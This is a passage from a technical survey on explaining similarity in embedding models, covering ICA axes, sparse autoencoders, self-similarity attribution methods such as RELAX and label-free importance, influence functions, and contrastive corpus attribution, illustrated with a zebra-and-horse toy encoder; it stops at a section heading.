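Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions without using labels. It picks axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible, so a vector's value on one axis reveals little about its values on the others. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, applied it to GloVe, an older set of 300-dimensional word vectors. They whitened the vectors, rotated them to the independent axes and rescaled each vector to length 1. They then named each axis after the words with the highest values on it.

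"Ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485 in this space. Their values on an axis named "spectrum" are 0.535 and 0.554, and the product of these values, 0.296, is 61% of the cosine. The next largest contribution is 0.030, from "chemistry". "Ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" have a cosine of 0.260, of which 0.155 comes from an axis named "space". The axis names thus give the respects in which each pair is similar, which Goodman thought any claim of similarity should include.

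Yamagiwa and colleagues also split the cosine of "ultraviolet" and "light" along the directions of greatest variation. The total was still 0.485, because the two sets of axes differ only by a rotation, but it was the sum of many small products on axes that nobody could name. The rotated zebra encoder has the same problem.

With 300 axes, some products will be fairly large by chance. The fourth largest product for "ultraviolet" and "light" was 0.014, on the "boxing" axis. Yamagiwa and colleagues worked out how such products are distributed and corrected for testing 300 of them. Only the "spectrum" and "chemistry" axes were significant at the usual 5% level. Their products add up to 0.326. The remaining third or so of the cosine comes from axes that can't individually be distinguished from noise.

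The axes seem to reflect more than the details of one model. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on GloVe and four language models and found more than 100 axes whose meanings matched across all five. But the method explains the cosine of whitened vectors, which can differ from the cosine a search engine uses. It also cannot find more axes than the vectors have coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoders

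A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that limit. It is a small second network that learns to reconstruct an encoder's vectors, while the encoder itself stays unchanged. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, use this version for a vector x:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)), k)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The matrix W_enc produces m numbers, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to 0. Each remaining number zᵢ is the strength of a component with direction dᵢ, and b is an offset that all inputs share. Training adjusts the directions and the offset to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². An extra term in the loss trains components that never become active, so that they can become useful.

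The number of components, m, is usually much larger than the number of coordinates. This choice is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can store more concepts than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. This can work if each input involves only a few concepts.

Researchers had mostly used SAEs on the hidden layers of language models. Shin and Kim trained theirs on the final vectors that E5, a text encoder for search, produced for 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. Betti and colleagues trained SAEs on three location encoders, and Benson and colleagues trained them on AlphaEarth and a similar encoder, Tessera.

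| Study | Encoder | Coordinates | Components | Active per input | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Kim | E5 | 1,024 | 12,288 | 32 | 0.93 |
| Betti and colleagues | GeoCLIP, SatCLIP, Climplicit | Varies | Same as coordinates | About 20 | 0.52 to 0.99 |
| Benson and colleagues | AlphaEarth | 64 | 1,024 | About 16 | 0.97 |
| Benson and colleagues | Tessera | 128 | 1,024 | About 16 | 0.92 |

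Many of the components were specific. In E5, one responded to reviews of films and albums, and another to the number 21. In the location encoder Climplicit, components responded to rainforest in the Amazon basin and deserts in Australia. Another group responded to faults in the satellite images around Greenland. These components could reveal that two places are close in the latent space for a reason unrelated to the land.

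Shin and Kim also changed search results by setting a component to 0. They searched for sentences similar to one about the record for the longest jump at the Olympic trials, and the top results were about jumping. Without the component they had named "jumping activities", most of the top results were about records in other sports. But a sentence about the long jump record holder stayed in fourth place, so the concept had not disappeared completely. They describe four such searches and give no overall success rate. The altered query is an SAE reconstruction, so part of the change may come from what the SAE left out.

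Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare texts directly by their components. They run each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest strength each of 65,536 components reaches anywhere in the text. A user can then keep only the components relevant to a particular question. An ordinary encoder grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by content, such as money or counting objects. Using only the components related to reasoning grouped the solutions by how people had written them, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since".

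These groups were sometimes harder to tell apart. A language model given only the group descriptions put 55% to 75% of the solutions back in the right group, compared with 42% to 98% for the ordinary encoder's groups. Choosing the components also creates a new measure of similarity, so it does not explain why another encoder placed two texts close together. Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation that SAEs are not optimised for similarity.

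### Names given afterwards

An SAE's components have no names until someone labels them by looking at the inputs that activate them most. Shin and Kim had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, do this and told it to answer "Unlabelable" if the sentences had nothing in common. This guards against invented names, but a component can still have several meanings. One component responded to a football club, a ship and a Greek hero, all called Ajax. Saying that two sentences share the "Ajax" component would be accurate about the encoder, but a reader might wrongly assume that both were about football.

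Benson and colleagues raise a more serious problem. In their test, 88% of one SAE's components matched at most one of the 20 groups of map classes, while AlphaEarth's own coordinates matched a median of 12 groups. But 80% of the SAE's components matched no group. They also trained an SAE with fixed, random directions, so it could learn only when to use them, and 89% of its components matched at most one group.

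A component can look specific just because it is rarely active and so matches almost nothing. To match a class, a component had to be active on at least 30% of that class's pixels, but the average component was active on only 1.6% of all pixels. Apparent specificity is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts. Two places may share a random component only because their vectors lie in the same part of the latent space, which is what the component was supposed to explain.

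Training the directions did improve the reconstruction. With 16 active components, the trained SAE left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, and the one with random directions left 22%. But a better reconstruction doesn't show that the names given to the trained directions are right.

A more modest reading of the names may be enough for some purposes. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) derives the training objective of SAEs from a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of themes. On this view, a component is a theme that helps describe an input and need not correspond to a separate mechanism in the model. This reading supports the claim that two texts share a theme, but not that the encoder computes the theme as a separate step.

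### Omitted parts and cross terms

Splitting a dot product into an SAE's components is less tidy than splitting it into coordinates. Suppose a second input y has component strengths w₁, w₂, …, and every direction has length 1. Then

x · y = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ + Σ_{i≠j} zᵢwⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) + R

Only the first sum counts shared components. The second consists of cross terms, which arise because the directions are not at right angles. R contains every term that involves the offset b or the parts of the vectors the SAE did not reconstruct.

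The offset b alone can make up most of the total. If b is the average of images A, B and C, then b · b contributes 9.4 of the total of 12 for A and B. The product of A's and B's differences from the average contributes only 0.1, and the products of these differences with b contribute the rest.

The omitted part was largest for GeoCLIP, where Betti and colleagues' SAEs explained only 52% of the variance on one set of locations and 65% on another. Even a high percentage doesn't show which information was preserved. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two reconstructions with the same error and sparsity can preserve different information. A modified training objective reduced the distortion of linear predictions by about 11% on a layer of the language model GPT-2, with no increase in reconstruction error. Someone explaining a particular pair can measure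 the omission directly by comparing the dot product of the original vectors with that of the reconstructions.

There are many cross terms. In Shin and Kim's SAE, two sentences with 32 active components each give 1,024 products. If they share 8 components, 8 products belong to the first sum and the other 1,016 are cross terms. The average overlap between two directions, ignoring sign, was 0.0408. If every strength were 1, the shared components would contribute 8. The cross terms would typically add or subtract 1 or 2 if their signs were random, but they could add about 41 if all were positive.

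Shin and Kim interpret the low average overlap as a sign that the directions are independent. But random directions in a space with 1,024 dimensions would have an average overlap of only about 0.025. The average also covers all pairs of components, and components active in similar sentences may overlap more. A user can compute and report the cross terms for each pair of inputs, or use ICA instead. ICA's axes are at right angles, so they produce no cross terms, but there are far fewer of them to name.

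### Whether the components are stable

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that adding one to five adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the components that had been active for the noun alone. They were testing whether the active components of a phrase behave like a list of its properties. If they did, adding "yellow" to "shovel" would add components without removing those for "shovel", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

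The language model may cause part of this, since it computes a different vector for "shovel" after an adjective. When Bolik and colleagues built artificial vectors from known directions, sufficiently large SAEs mostly kept the expected components. Bolik and colleagues' measure also ignores strength, so losing a weak component counts as much as losing a strong one, even though a weak component contributes little to a dot product. Some losses are unavoidable in an SAE with a fixed number of active components, because once all 32 are in use, a new one can only become active if another drops out.

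Naming the components of a similarity does not make it more like human similarity. Bolik and colleagues also compared the overlap between two words' sets of active components with human judgments. The overlap was no better than cosine at recovering human categories such as birds, and it had almost no correlation with how typical people find the members of a category, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

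The components also depend on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 components. Many components of the larger one had close counterparts in the smaller one, but 657 did not.

This can happen in the zebra example. An SAE with one component each for "zebra on grass", "horse on grass" and "zebra on bare ground" reconstructs every image exactly with a single active component, while an SAE with separate components for animal and ground would need two active components each for A and B. But with the combined components, A and B have no active component in common, so their whole dot product of 12 is a cross term. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a more extreme result for vectors that all lie on one line. Infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these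 SAEs can use directions almost at right angles to each other.

More varied data leave less freedom in choosing the components. With ten animals on ten kinds of ground, a separate component for every combination would require 100 components, while one for each animal and each kind of ground would require only 20. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a theorem based on this idea. It assumes that every vector is exactly a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, that these directions do not overlap too much, and that the data cover the possible combinations well. Under these assumptions, no other set can describe the vectors exactly with fewer active components per input, and any smaller set needs at least twice as many active components for some inputs.

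Real SAEs do not reconstruct vectors exactly, so Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two large text encoders, one from Google and one from Nvidia. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 components. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 components had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for the directions of greatest variation.

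A match required a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. In two dimensions, this threshold would count the axes of the original and rotated zebra encoders as matching. In thousands of dimensions, such a match is very unlikely to happen by chance, but the two directions can still give noticeably different splits of the same dot product. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that matching directions need not respond to the same inputs, although in the GPT-2 comparison they usually did. Peng and colleagues also matched components by when they were active. By that test, 60% to 66% of the components in the SAEs with 4,096 components had a match at every larger size.

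The components that do change can alter an explanation. In the Google encoder, one component of the SAE with 4,096 components responded to both mathematical transformations and questions about the Transformers toy robots. The SAE with 131,072 components had separate components for the two. A page on linear algebra and a page on toy robots could therefore share a component in the smaller SAE but not in the larger one.

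## Explaining the representation of one input as a whole

Finding and naming the components of a vector takes a lot of work, and the result depends on how someone chose the components. A user can avoid this by explaining the whole vector instead. A feature of the input then matters if removing it moves the vector.

The self-similarity target expresses this as a single number, the similarity between the vector of an altered input x̃ and the vector of the original input x:

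γ(x̃) = sim(f(x), f(x̃))

The method alters the input and compares the resulting vector with the original's, which stays fixed. The method needs no labels, comparison images or named directions. In the zebra example, the cosine similarity of image A's vector with itself is 1. Removing the grass lowers it to 0.71, removing the stripes to 0.89 and removing the hooves to 0.98, so the grass matters most for A's vector.

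### From class scores to a dot product

Crabbé and van der Schaar arrived at such a target by starting from a classifier. An attribution method explains one class at a time, so a classifier with d classes has d sets of scores. They proposed adding these up, with each class weighted by its predicted probability:

bᵢ(x) = f₁(x) aᵢ(f₁, x) + f₂(x) aᵢ(f₂, x) + … + f_d(x) aᵢ(f_d, x)

Here aᵢ(fⱼ, x) is the score of feature i when the target is the probability of class j. If one class has a probability close to 1, the combined scores are close to the usual scores for that class. For image A, stripes score 0.42 for "zebra" (probability 0.73) and −0.42 for "horse" (probability 0.27), so the combined score for stripes is 0.73 × 0.42 − 0.27 × 0.42 = 0.19.

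Computing a separate set of scores for every class is expensive. But Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and many other methods are linear, so they give the same result in a single run on the function

γ(x̃) = f₁(x) f₁(x̃) + f₂(x) f₂(x̃) + … + f_d(x) f_d(x̃)

The weights fⱼ(x) come from the original input and stay constant. Only fⱼ(x̃) changes as the method alters the input.

The outputs in this formula don't have to be probabilities. If f is an encoder, the sum is the dot product f(x) · f(x̃), which is the self-similarity target with the dot product as the measure. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the resulting scores label-free feature importance. The weights are no longer class probabilities, but there is still a reason to use them. In a layer that ends with ReLU, an inactive coordinate is 0 and drops out of the sum, while a strongly active one gets more weight.

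For image A, whose vector is (3, 3), the target is

γ(s, h, g) = 3(2s + h) + 3(3g) = 6s + 3h + 9g

so stripes get 6, hooves 3 and grass 9.

The weights also make the scores independent of the choice of axes. In the rotated zebra encoder, A's vector is (4.24, 0), so only the first coordinate has a nonzero weight. Its Shapley values are 1.41, 0.71 and 2.12, and multiplying them by 4.24 gives 6, 3 and 9 again. An unweighted average over the coordinates changes with the axes. Wickstrøm and colleagues used the average of all the coordinates' gradients as a baseline for RELAX. On the original zebra encoder, that average is 1 for stripes, 0.5 for hooves and 1.5 for grass. On the rotated one, it is 0, 0 and 2.12, which wrongly suggests that the animal has no effect on the representation.

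### What the scores add up to

For a method that satisfies completeness, the scores add up to the squared length of the vector minus a baseline value b₀, because the target at the original input is the dot product of the vector with itself:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = f(x) · f(x) − b₀ = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀

For Integrated Gradients, b₀ is f(x) · f(x′), where x′ is the baseline input. In the zebra example, the featureless image has the vector (0, 0), so b₀ is 0 and the scores add up to 3² + 3² = 18.

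The baseline affects what the scores explain. With the horse on grass (B) as the baseline, b₀ is 12, and the stripes get all of the remaining 6 because they are the only feature in which A and B differ. A real encoder may give even a black photograph a vector far from zero, in which case the scores cover only part of the squared length.

The dot product is an imperfect measure of whether a vector has stayed in place, because doubling the vector's length moves the vector but also doubles the dot product. Cosine similarity avoids this problem, but it is highest at the original input. Its slope there is zero, so the plain gradient gives every feature a score of 0.

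*HiLRP* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding which pixels support an encoder's tendency to treat an image and its mirror image alike. It takes the cosine between the two images' vectors and passes this number backwards through the network's layers, dividing it among the units of each layer while preserving the total. Because the cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, the pixels' scores would otherwise add up to zero. The paper therefore treats the lengths as constants, which turns the cosine back into a dot product divided by a fixed number.

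### Hiding random parts of an image

RELAX uses the cosine version of the target and avoids gradients. Like RISE, it multiplies the image by many random masks. If h is the original image's vector and h̄ₙ is the vector of the image under mask n, the score of the pixel in row i and column j is

R_ij = (1/N) Σₙ cos(h, h̄ₙ) M_ij(n)

where M_ij(n) runs from 0, if the mask hides the pixel, to 1, if the pixel is fully visible. A pixel gets a high score if the masks that leave it visible also tend to preserve the direction of the vector.

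RELAX keeps each feature of image A half the time and gives stripes a score of 0.42, hooves 0.41 and grass 0.45. The order is the same as for label-free importance, but the scores are close together because each mask's cosine counts towards the score of every feature the mask leaves visible.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also estimate how uncertain each score is:

U_ij = (1/N) Σₙ (cos(h, h̄ₙ) − R_ij)² M_ij(n)

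A pixel's uncertainty is large when the cosine varies a lot among the masks that leave the pixel visible. The experiments used a version of R_ij that divides by the sum of the pixel's mask values instead of by N, which makes it the average cosine while the pixel is visible. A variant, U-RELAX, sets a pixel's score to 0 if its uncertainty is above a threshold. In one photograph, this removed a bird in the background from the explanation.

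They used 3,000 masks per image and state that this keeps the error in a score below 0.01 with 99% probability. But their formula requires N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²) masks to keep the error below t with probability 1 − δ, which is about 26,500 masks in this case. With 3,000 masks, the formula only guarantees an error below about 0.03, and an error that large could change the order of the three zebra scores. The error they measured on ten photographs was much smaller than the formula allows, so 3,000 masks may still be enough in practice.

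*REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) points out a different weakness in the uncertainty estimate. The estimate measures how much a pixel's score varies, but users want to know whether the pixel is important. If every score above 2 counts as important, a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is important just as surely as one with 5.6 ± 0.1. REPEAT runs RELAX ten times and, in each run, marks the pixels that score above the image's average. It uses these marks to estimate the probability p that a pixel is important, and reports p(1 − p) as the uncertainty.

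The new estimate doesn't fully separate the size of a pixel's score from its certainty. It weights each mark by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the image. A pixel marked in all ten runs, but always with half the highest score, therefore gets p = 0.5 and the greatest possible uncertainty.

### How rescaling changes the scores

Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that label-free importance stays the same when the latent space is rotated or reflected. The proof does not cover uneven stretching. If the second coordinate of the zebra encoder is divided by 3, A's vector becomes (3, 1) and the target becomes

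γ(s, h, g) = 3(2s + h) + 1 × g = 6s + 3h + g

| Scores for image A | Stripes | Hooves | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free importance, original encoder | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Label-free importance, second coordinate divided by 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| RELAX, original encoder | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| RELAX, second coordinate divided by 3 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Grass falls from first place to last with both methods, while the zebra classifier's predictions stay the same for every image. Under label-free importance, the score for grass falls ninefold because the coordinate enters the dot product twice, once as the weight and once as the quantity being explained.

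### Training a network to produce the masks

RELAX is slow because it runs the encoder thousands of times for each image. Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, measured about 2 seconds per image on a fast graphics card. Their own method, NEM-U, took 0.002 seconds. It trains a second network to look at an image and produce a mask directly, while the encoder stays unchanged. The second network also receives the encoder's intermediate results, so it doesn't have to analyse the image from scratch. Training minimises

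−λ₁ cos(f(x), f(m ⊙ x)) + λ₂ ‖m‖₁ + B

where m is the mask, m ⊙ x is the image with each pixel dimmed by its mask value, and ‖m‖₁ is the size of the mask. The first term rewards masks that preserve the direction of the vector, and the second rewards small masks. B is meant to discourage half-transparent masks, by penalising those whose visible and hidden parts have similar vectors. Møller and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ by looking at the resulting masks, so how much of an image gets highlighted is partly a matter of taste.

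Unlike a RELAX heatmap, a NEM-U mask shows a set of features that together are enough to keep the vector roughly in place, without ranking them. In the zebra example, the best set of two features is stripes and grass, which preserves a cosine of 0.98 with A. If the mask could keep only one feature, any of the three would give the same cosine of 0.71. There may therefore be no good answer to which feature in the set matters most. But a user can check the whole set at once by running the masked image through the encoder.

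The masking network is fast once trained, but training takes time, and Møller and colleagues found that its masks looked different depending on the collection of photographs it was trained on. Two people could get different explanations of the same vector from the same encoder if they trained the masking network on different photographs.

### Training examples as the explanans

Someone can also explain a vector by citing training examples instead of features. The simplest method lists the training examples whose vectors are closest to it. Another method, SimplEx, tries to rebuild the vector as a mixture of training vectors:

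f(x) ≈ w₁ f(x¹) + w₂ f(x²) + … + w_N f(x^N)

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the method chooses them to make the mixture as close to f(x) as possible. If the training set contained only images B and C, the best mixture for A would be 69% B and 31% C. This gives (1.62, 2.08), which is still 1.66 away from A's vector, (3, 3). The weights add up to 1 even when the mixture is a poor match, so the explanation should include the remaining distance. The weights also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Dividing the second coordinate by 3 changes the best mixture to 20% B and 80% C.

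Influence methods ask what would have happened if an example had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too long, so influence functions estimate the change in the loss on an input x:

change in loss ≈ (1/N) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xⁿ)

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss on one example responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the average training loss. A positive result means removing the example xⁿ would raise the loss on x. An autoencoder's loss also depends on its decoder, so Crabbé and van der Schaar take the gradients with respect to the encoder's parameters only.

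Contrastive losses don't fit this formula, because every term involves a whole batch of examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar saw no obvious solution in 2022. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) offers one for models like CLIP. To estimate the effect of removing an image–caption pair, the method handles the pair's two roles in the loss separately. It directly removes the pair's own terms, in which the image and caption should match. The pair also serves as a negative example in the terms of other pairs in the batch, and the method uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of reducing its weight there from 1 to 0. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) extends influence functions to any loss that cannot be split into separate terms for each example.

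An effect on the loss is different from an effect on the vector. For example, rotating an autoencoder's latent space and adjusting the decoder to match changes the vectors but not the loss. But influence functions can also estimate changes in other quantities that vary smoothly with the parameters. In principle, a user could replace the loss on x with the cosine between A and B and estimate how much each training example contributed to their similarity.

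### Similar examples and influential examples

Describing a vector by its nearest neighbours uses similarity to explain the vector, whereas someone who asks why a photo search returned the horse wants the similarity itself explained. Confusing the two leads to circular explanations, such as saying that the search places A near the horse because the horse is A's nearest neighbour.

Closeness also does not show that training on an example influenced the vector, so that claim needs separate evidence. An encoder could place A close to a photograph that was not in its training data, and deleting that photograph would not change A's vector.

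*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that can show passages from its training data that resemble a piece of its output. Influence functions required too much computation at that scale, so the system searches for similar vectors instead. The paper describes the result as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". The similarity also depends on a different encoder, which produced the vectors of the training passages. A small network translates Steerling-8B's vectors into that encoder's latent space.

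There is evidence that the proxy is weak. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets each and compared 12 ways of scoring training documents. Scores based on gradients, including influence functions, had a negligible correlation with scores based on the similarity of the documents' embeddings. Scores from one of these two kinds of method predicted which of two documents a method of the other kind would rank higher with at most 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

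The gradient-based scores are estimates, and Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to find a document's true influence. Their results show that the two kinds of score are not interchangeable, but they don't show that the gradient-based ones are right. A list of similar training examples can still help a user see which inputs the model treats as similar, as long as nobody presents it as a list of causes.

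### Comparing encoders trained on different tasks

Explanations of whole vectors can be used to compare encoders that share no outputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three autoencoders on handwritten digits, each with a different pretext task (a task used only to train the encoder). One reconstructed the digits, one removed noise from them and one filled in missing parts. As a fourth encoder, they used a classifier trained on the same digits, up to its last hidden layer. For each pair of encoders, they measured the correlation between the heatmaps for the same image, and between the scores for how close 1,000 training examples were to that image.

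| Compared encoders | Correlation of heatmaps | Correlation of example scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two autoencoders | 0.31 to 0.39 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| An autoencoder and the classifier | 0.32 to 0.44 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that representations from different pretext tasks are not interchangeable. They note that the heatmaps agreed about as well as records of where two people look in the same picture typically do. Switching from a pretext task to training with labels changed which pixels the heatmaps marked as important about as much as switching from one pretext task to another.

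The example scores were much less alike. Only the nearest neighbours score above 0, so if all neighbours count equally, a correlation of about 0.1 means that two encoders shared roughly a tenth of an image's neighbours. The two kinds of explanation were sometimes consistent with each other. For one ambiguous digit, a loop at the bottom was less important to the reconstruction encoder than to the others, and the reconstruction encoder's closest training example was a poor match. Only the classifier's closest example showed the same digit.

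These numbers do not show how much of the disagreement comes from the pretext task. The tables do not compare two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting points, which might also disagree. Scaling could also contribute, since a decoder can undo any stretching of the latent space. For image A, the label-free scores from the original and rescaled zebra encoders have a correlation of −0.40.

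### Whether anyone needs this explanation

One objection to the self-similarity target is that knowing what is "important for the representation" doesn't answer any question users have. The photo searcher wants to know why the horse came first. The scores of 6, 3 and 9 for image A can't explain that, because they would be the same if the other zebra had come first or if the collection had contained neither animal. Lin and colleagues observed that the important pixels were often spread over several objects. This points to the same problem, since a vector that describes a whole scene depends on most of the scene.

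The usual reply is that the self-similarity target needs no prior hypothesis. Someone who doesn't yet know what an encoder responds to cannot choose good comparison examples, but can still ask which parts of an image affect its vector. Wickstrøm and colleagues did this with a photograph of two birds, one in the foreground and one in the background. The SimCLR encoder depended mostly on the foreground bird, while a supervised encoder and another label-free one also responded to the second bird. They also applied RELAX to an older, hand-designed method that describes images by the directions of their edges. For a photograph of a cat on a staircase, that method's vector depended heavily on a cord running along the stairs. A developer could use such findings to choose between encoders, even with no particular search result to explain.

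Biologists have a similar need when they reduce each cell's thousands of gene measurements to a point on a two-dimensional map, as they often do to look for clusters. In *MEDALLION*, Jung, He and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to reproduce such a map of immune cells, applied Integrated Gradients to each of the map's two coordinates, and added up the absolute values for each gene. The ten highest-scoring genes for B cells, a type of immune cell, included two well-known markers of that type. The top genes for natural killer cells also included known markers, even though these cells did not form a distinct region on the map.

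Nobody had to name a gene in advance, but the researchers used existing cell-type labels to group the scores and judge them. The scores also depend on the map's orientation, which is arbitrary. The mapping method, t-SNE, is meant to preserve which cells are close together, and rotating the map doesn't affect that. But rotation can change how the genes rank, because each score adds up absolute values. A gene that contributes (3, 0) to a cell's position scores 3 and one that contributes (2, 2) scores 4, but after a 45-degree rotation they score 4.24 and 2.83. Jung and colleagues also warn that their network may use different genes from the original mapping method, and that the scores don't show causal relationships.

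People may also judge these explanations by the wrong standard. In a small study, Wickstrøm and colleagues showed 13 people ten photographs with six heatmaps each, and asked which best matched how they would explain the image's important content. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes and U-RELAX got 29. This shows that the heatmaps highlighted what people find important in a picture. But people looking at the zebra may well vote against a heatmap that correctly shows that the representation depends on the grass.

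The objection therefore applies to the photo searcher, but the self-similarity target suits people who are inspecting an encoder before they have a specific question. Once they want to know why an image is close to certain other images, the target has to include those images.

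## Explaining similarity to a chosen set of examples

The photo searcher asks why the horse on grass (B) ranked above the other zebra (C). Philosophers studied contrastive questions like this long before anyone asked them about encoders.

### Why this rather than that

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened rather than any of a set of alternatives. They usually leave the alternatives unstated because the context makes them clear. For example, "He was hungry" is a good answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" if the question means "Why did he eat the apple rather than give it back to Eve?", but not if it means "Why did he eat the apple rather than another fruit?"

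Sometimes the alternatives determine whether a question has an answer. Paresis is a disease that only some people with untreated syphilis develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and her other sons do not, the answer is his untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club has had untreated syphilis, his syphilis cannot explain why he has paresis and they do not.

Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, defends the view that people explain things by giving their causes. Any event has many causes, so this view doesn't settle which to cite. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that the choice depends on the foil, the alternative that the question contrasts with the fact. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while a failure to store food may explain why India had a famine and other countries did not. A good answer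 typically cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

The fact and the foil can both be true. For example, two countries can both have a famine in the same year, and image A could be equally similar to the horse and to the other zebra. Lipton leaves open how to explain a contrast when several differences work against each other. Attribution methods handle such cases by assigning a number to each difference.

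### Corpus and foil

Lin and colleagues turned this kind of question into an explanation target. The user chooses a corpus of n examples, to which similarity is to be explained, and a foil of m examples to contrast with it. The target for an input x is its average cosine with the corpus minus its average cosine with the foil:

γ(x) = (1/n) Σ_c cos(f(x), f(c)) − (1/m) Σ_v cos(f(x), f(v))

where c runs over the corpus and v over the foil. Lin and colleagues call this number contrastive corpus similarity, and they call the resulting attributions COCOA, for contrastive corpus attribution. "Contrastive" refers to the form of the question, not to contrastive learning, and the method works with any encoder. The vectors of the examples stay fixed while the attribution method alters x.

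In the zebra example, using dot products instead of cosines and the featureless image as the baseline, the Shapley values for image A are:

| Target | Stripes | Hooves | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to C (zebra on bare ground) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Similarity to B (horse on grass) | 2 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Similarity to C rather than B | 4 | 2 | −9 | −3 |

The last row is the first minus the second, because Shapley values are linear. Its sum is negative because A is closer to the horse. The photo searcher asked the opposite question, why B rather than C, so the signs reverse, and grass gets 9, stripes −4 and hooves −2. Grass is the only feature of A that favours the horse, and it outweighs the two that favour the other zebra. With cosines, removing one feature at a time gives the same signs and order.

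Hooves affect the contrast even though both animals have them, because A's hooves add 3 to its similarity to C and only 1 to its similarity to B. The contributions differ because stripes and hooves share a coordinate, and C has a higher value on it than B. A feature of A gets a score of 0 only if it contributes equally to both similarities.

RISE scores need a correction before their signs show which side a feature favours. For C rather than B, with each feature kept half the time, RISE gives stripes 0.5, hooves −0.5 and grass −6, which wrongly suggests that hooves favour the horse. The average target over all masks is −1.5, and subtracting it from each score gives 2, 1 and −4.5, which are half the Shapley values. The correction doesn't change the order of the features, so it matters only for the signs.

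This target resembles an early proposal by Bengt Hansson, discussed by van Fraassen, that a good answer makes the fact more probable than the alternatives are on average. Van Fraassen objects that taking vitamin C would then explain why someone recovered from a cold, even if they would have recovered without it, because people who take it nearly always recover. COCOA avoids this problem because the attribution method also computes the target with the feature removed.

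### Comparison with a linear classifier

Lin and colleagues proved that contrastive corpus similarity is a dot product:

γ(x) = (f(x)/‖f(x)‖) · d

The direction d is the average of the corpus's vectors minus the average of the foil's, with every vector first rescaled to length 1. A feature with a high score turns the input's vector towards the corpus and away from the foil. The direction d is also the simplest kind of concept vector.

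A linear classifier for two classes also multiplies the input's vector by a fixed set of weights. Training chooses those weights to predict labels, whereas d depends only on the two averages. In the zebra example with dot products, subtracting B's vector from C's gives (2, −3), while the zebra classifier's weights are (1, 0). The ground affects the difference (2, −3) because the two photographs show different ground as well as different animals.

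More examples can remove this difference. Suppose the corpus also contains a zebra on grass and the foil also contains a horse on bare ground. The corpus average is then (3, 1.5) and the foil average is (1, 1.5), and subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0). A's scores become 4, 2 and 0, twice its scores for the log-odds of "zebra". With these four photographs, the method reproduces the explanation for "zebra", a class the encoder never had.

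The examples can therefore supply the missing label, but they don't have to. The photo searcher's corpus, for instance, is a single photograph that doesn't need a class label.

A trained classifier has one advantage over d, the difference between averages, because its weights can compensate for a rescaling of the coordinates and d cannot. For example, dividing the grass coordinate by 3 changes A's scores for C rather than B from 4, 2 and −9 to 4, 2 and −1.

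Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used a classifier instead of a corpus. They trained image networks to place photographs of the same class close together, then fitted a separate linear classifier to the vectors and explained its class scores. Their main method, Grad-CAM, combines the activations of a late layer with the gradients of a class score. The heatmaps tended to be more faithful to the model, less complex and less sensitive to small changes in the image than those of ordinary classifiers. But they differed less from one class to another, which makes them less useful for explaining why an image looks like one class rather than another. The approach also requires labels for all the training images.

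### Tests on three encoders

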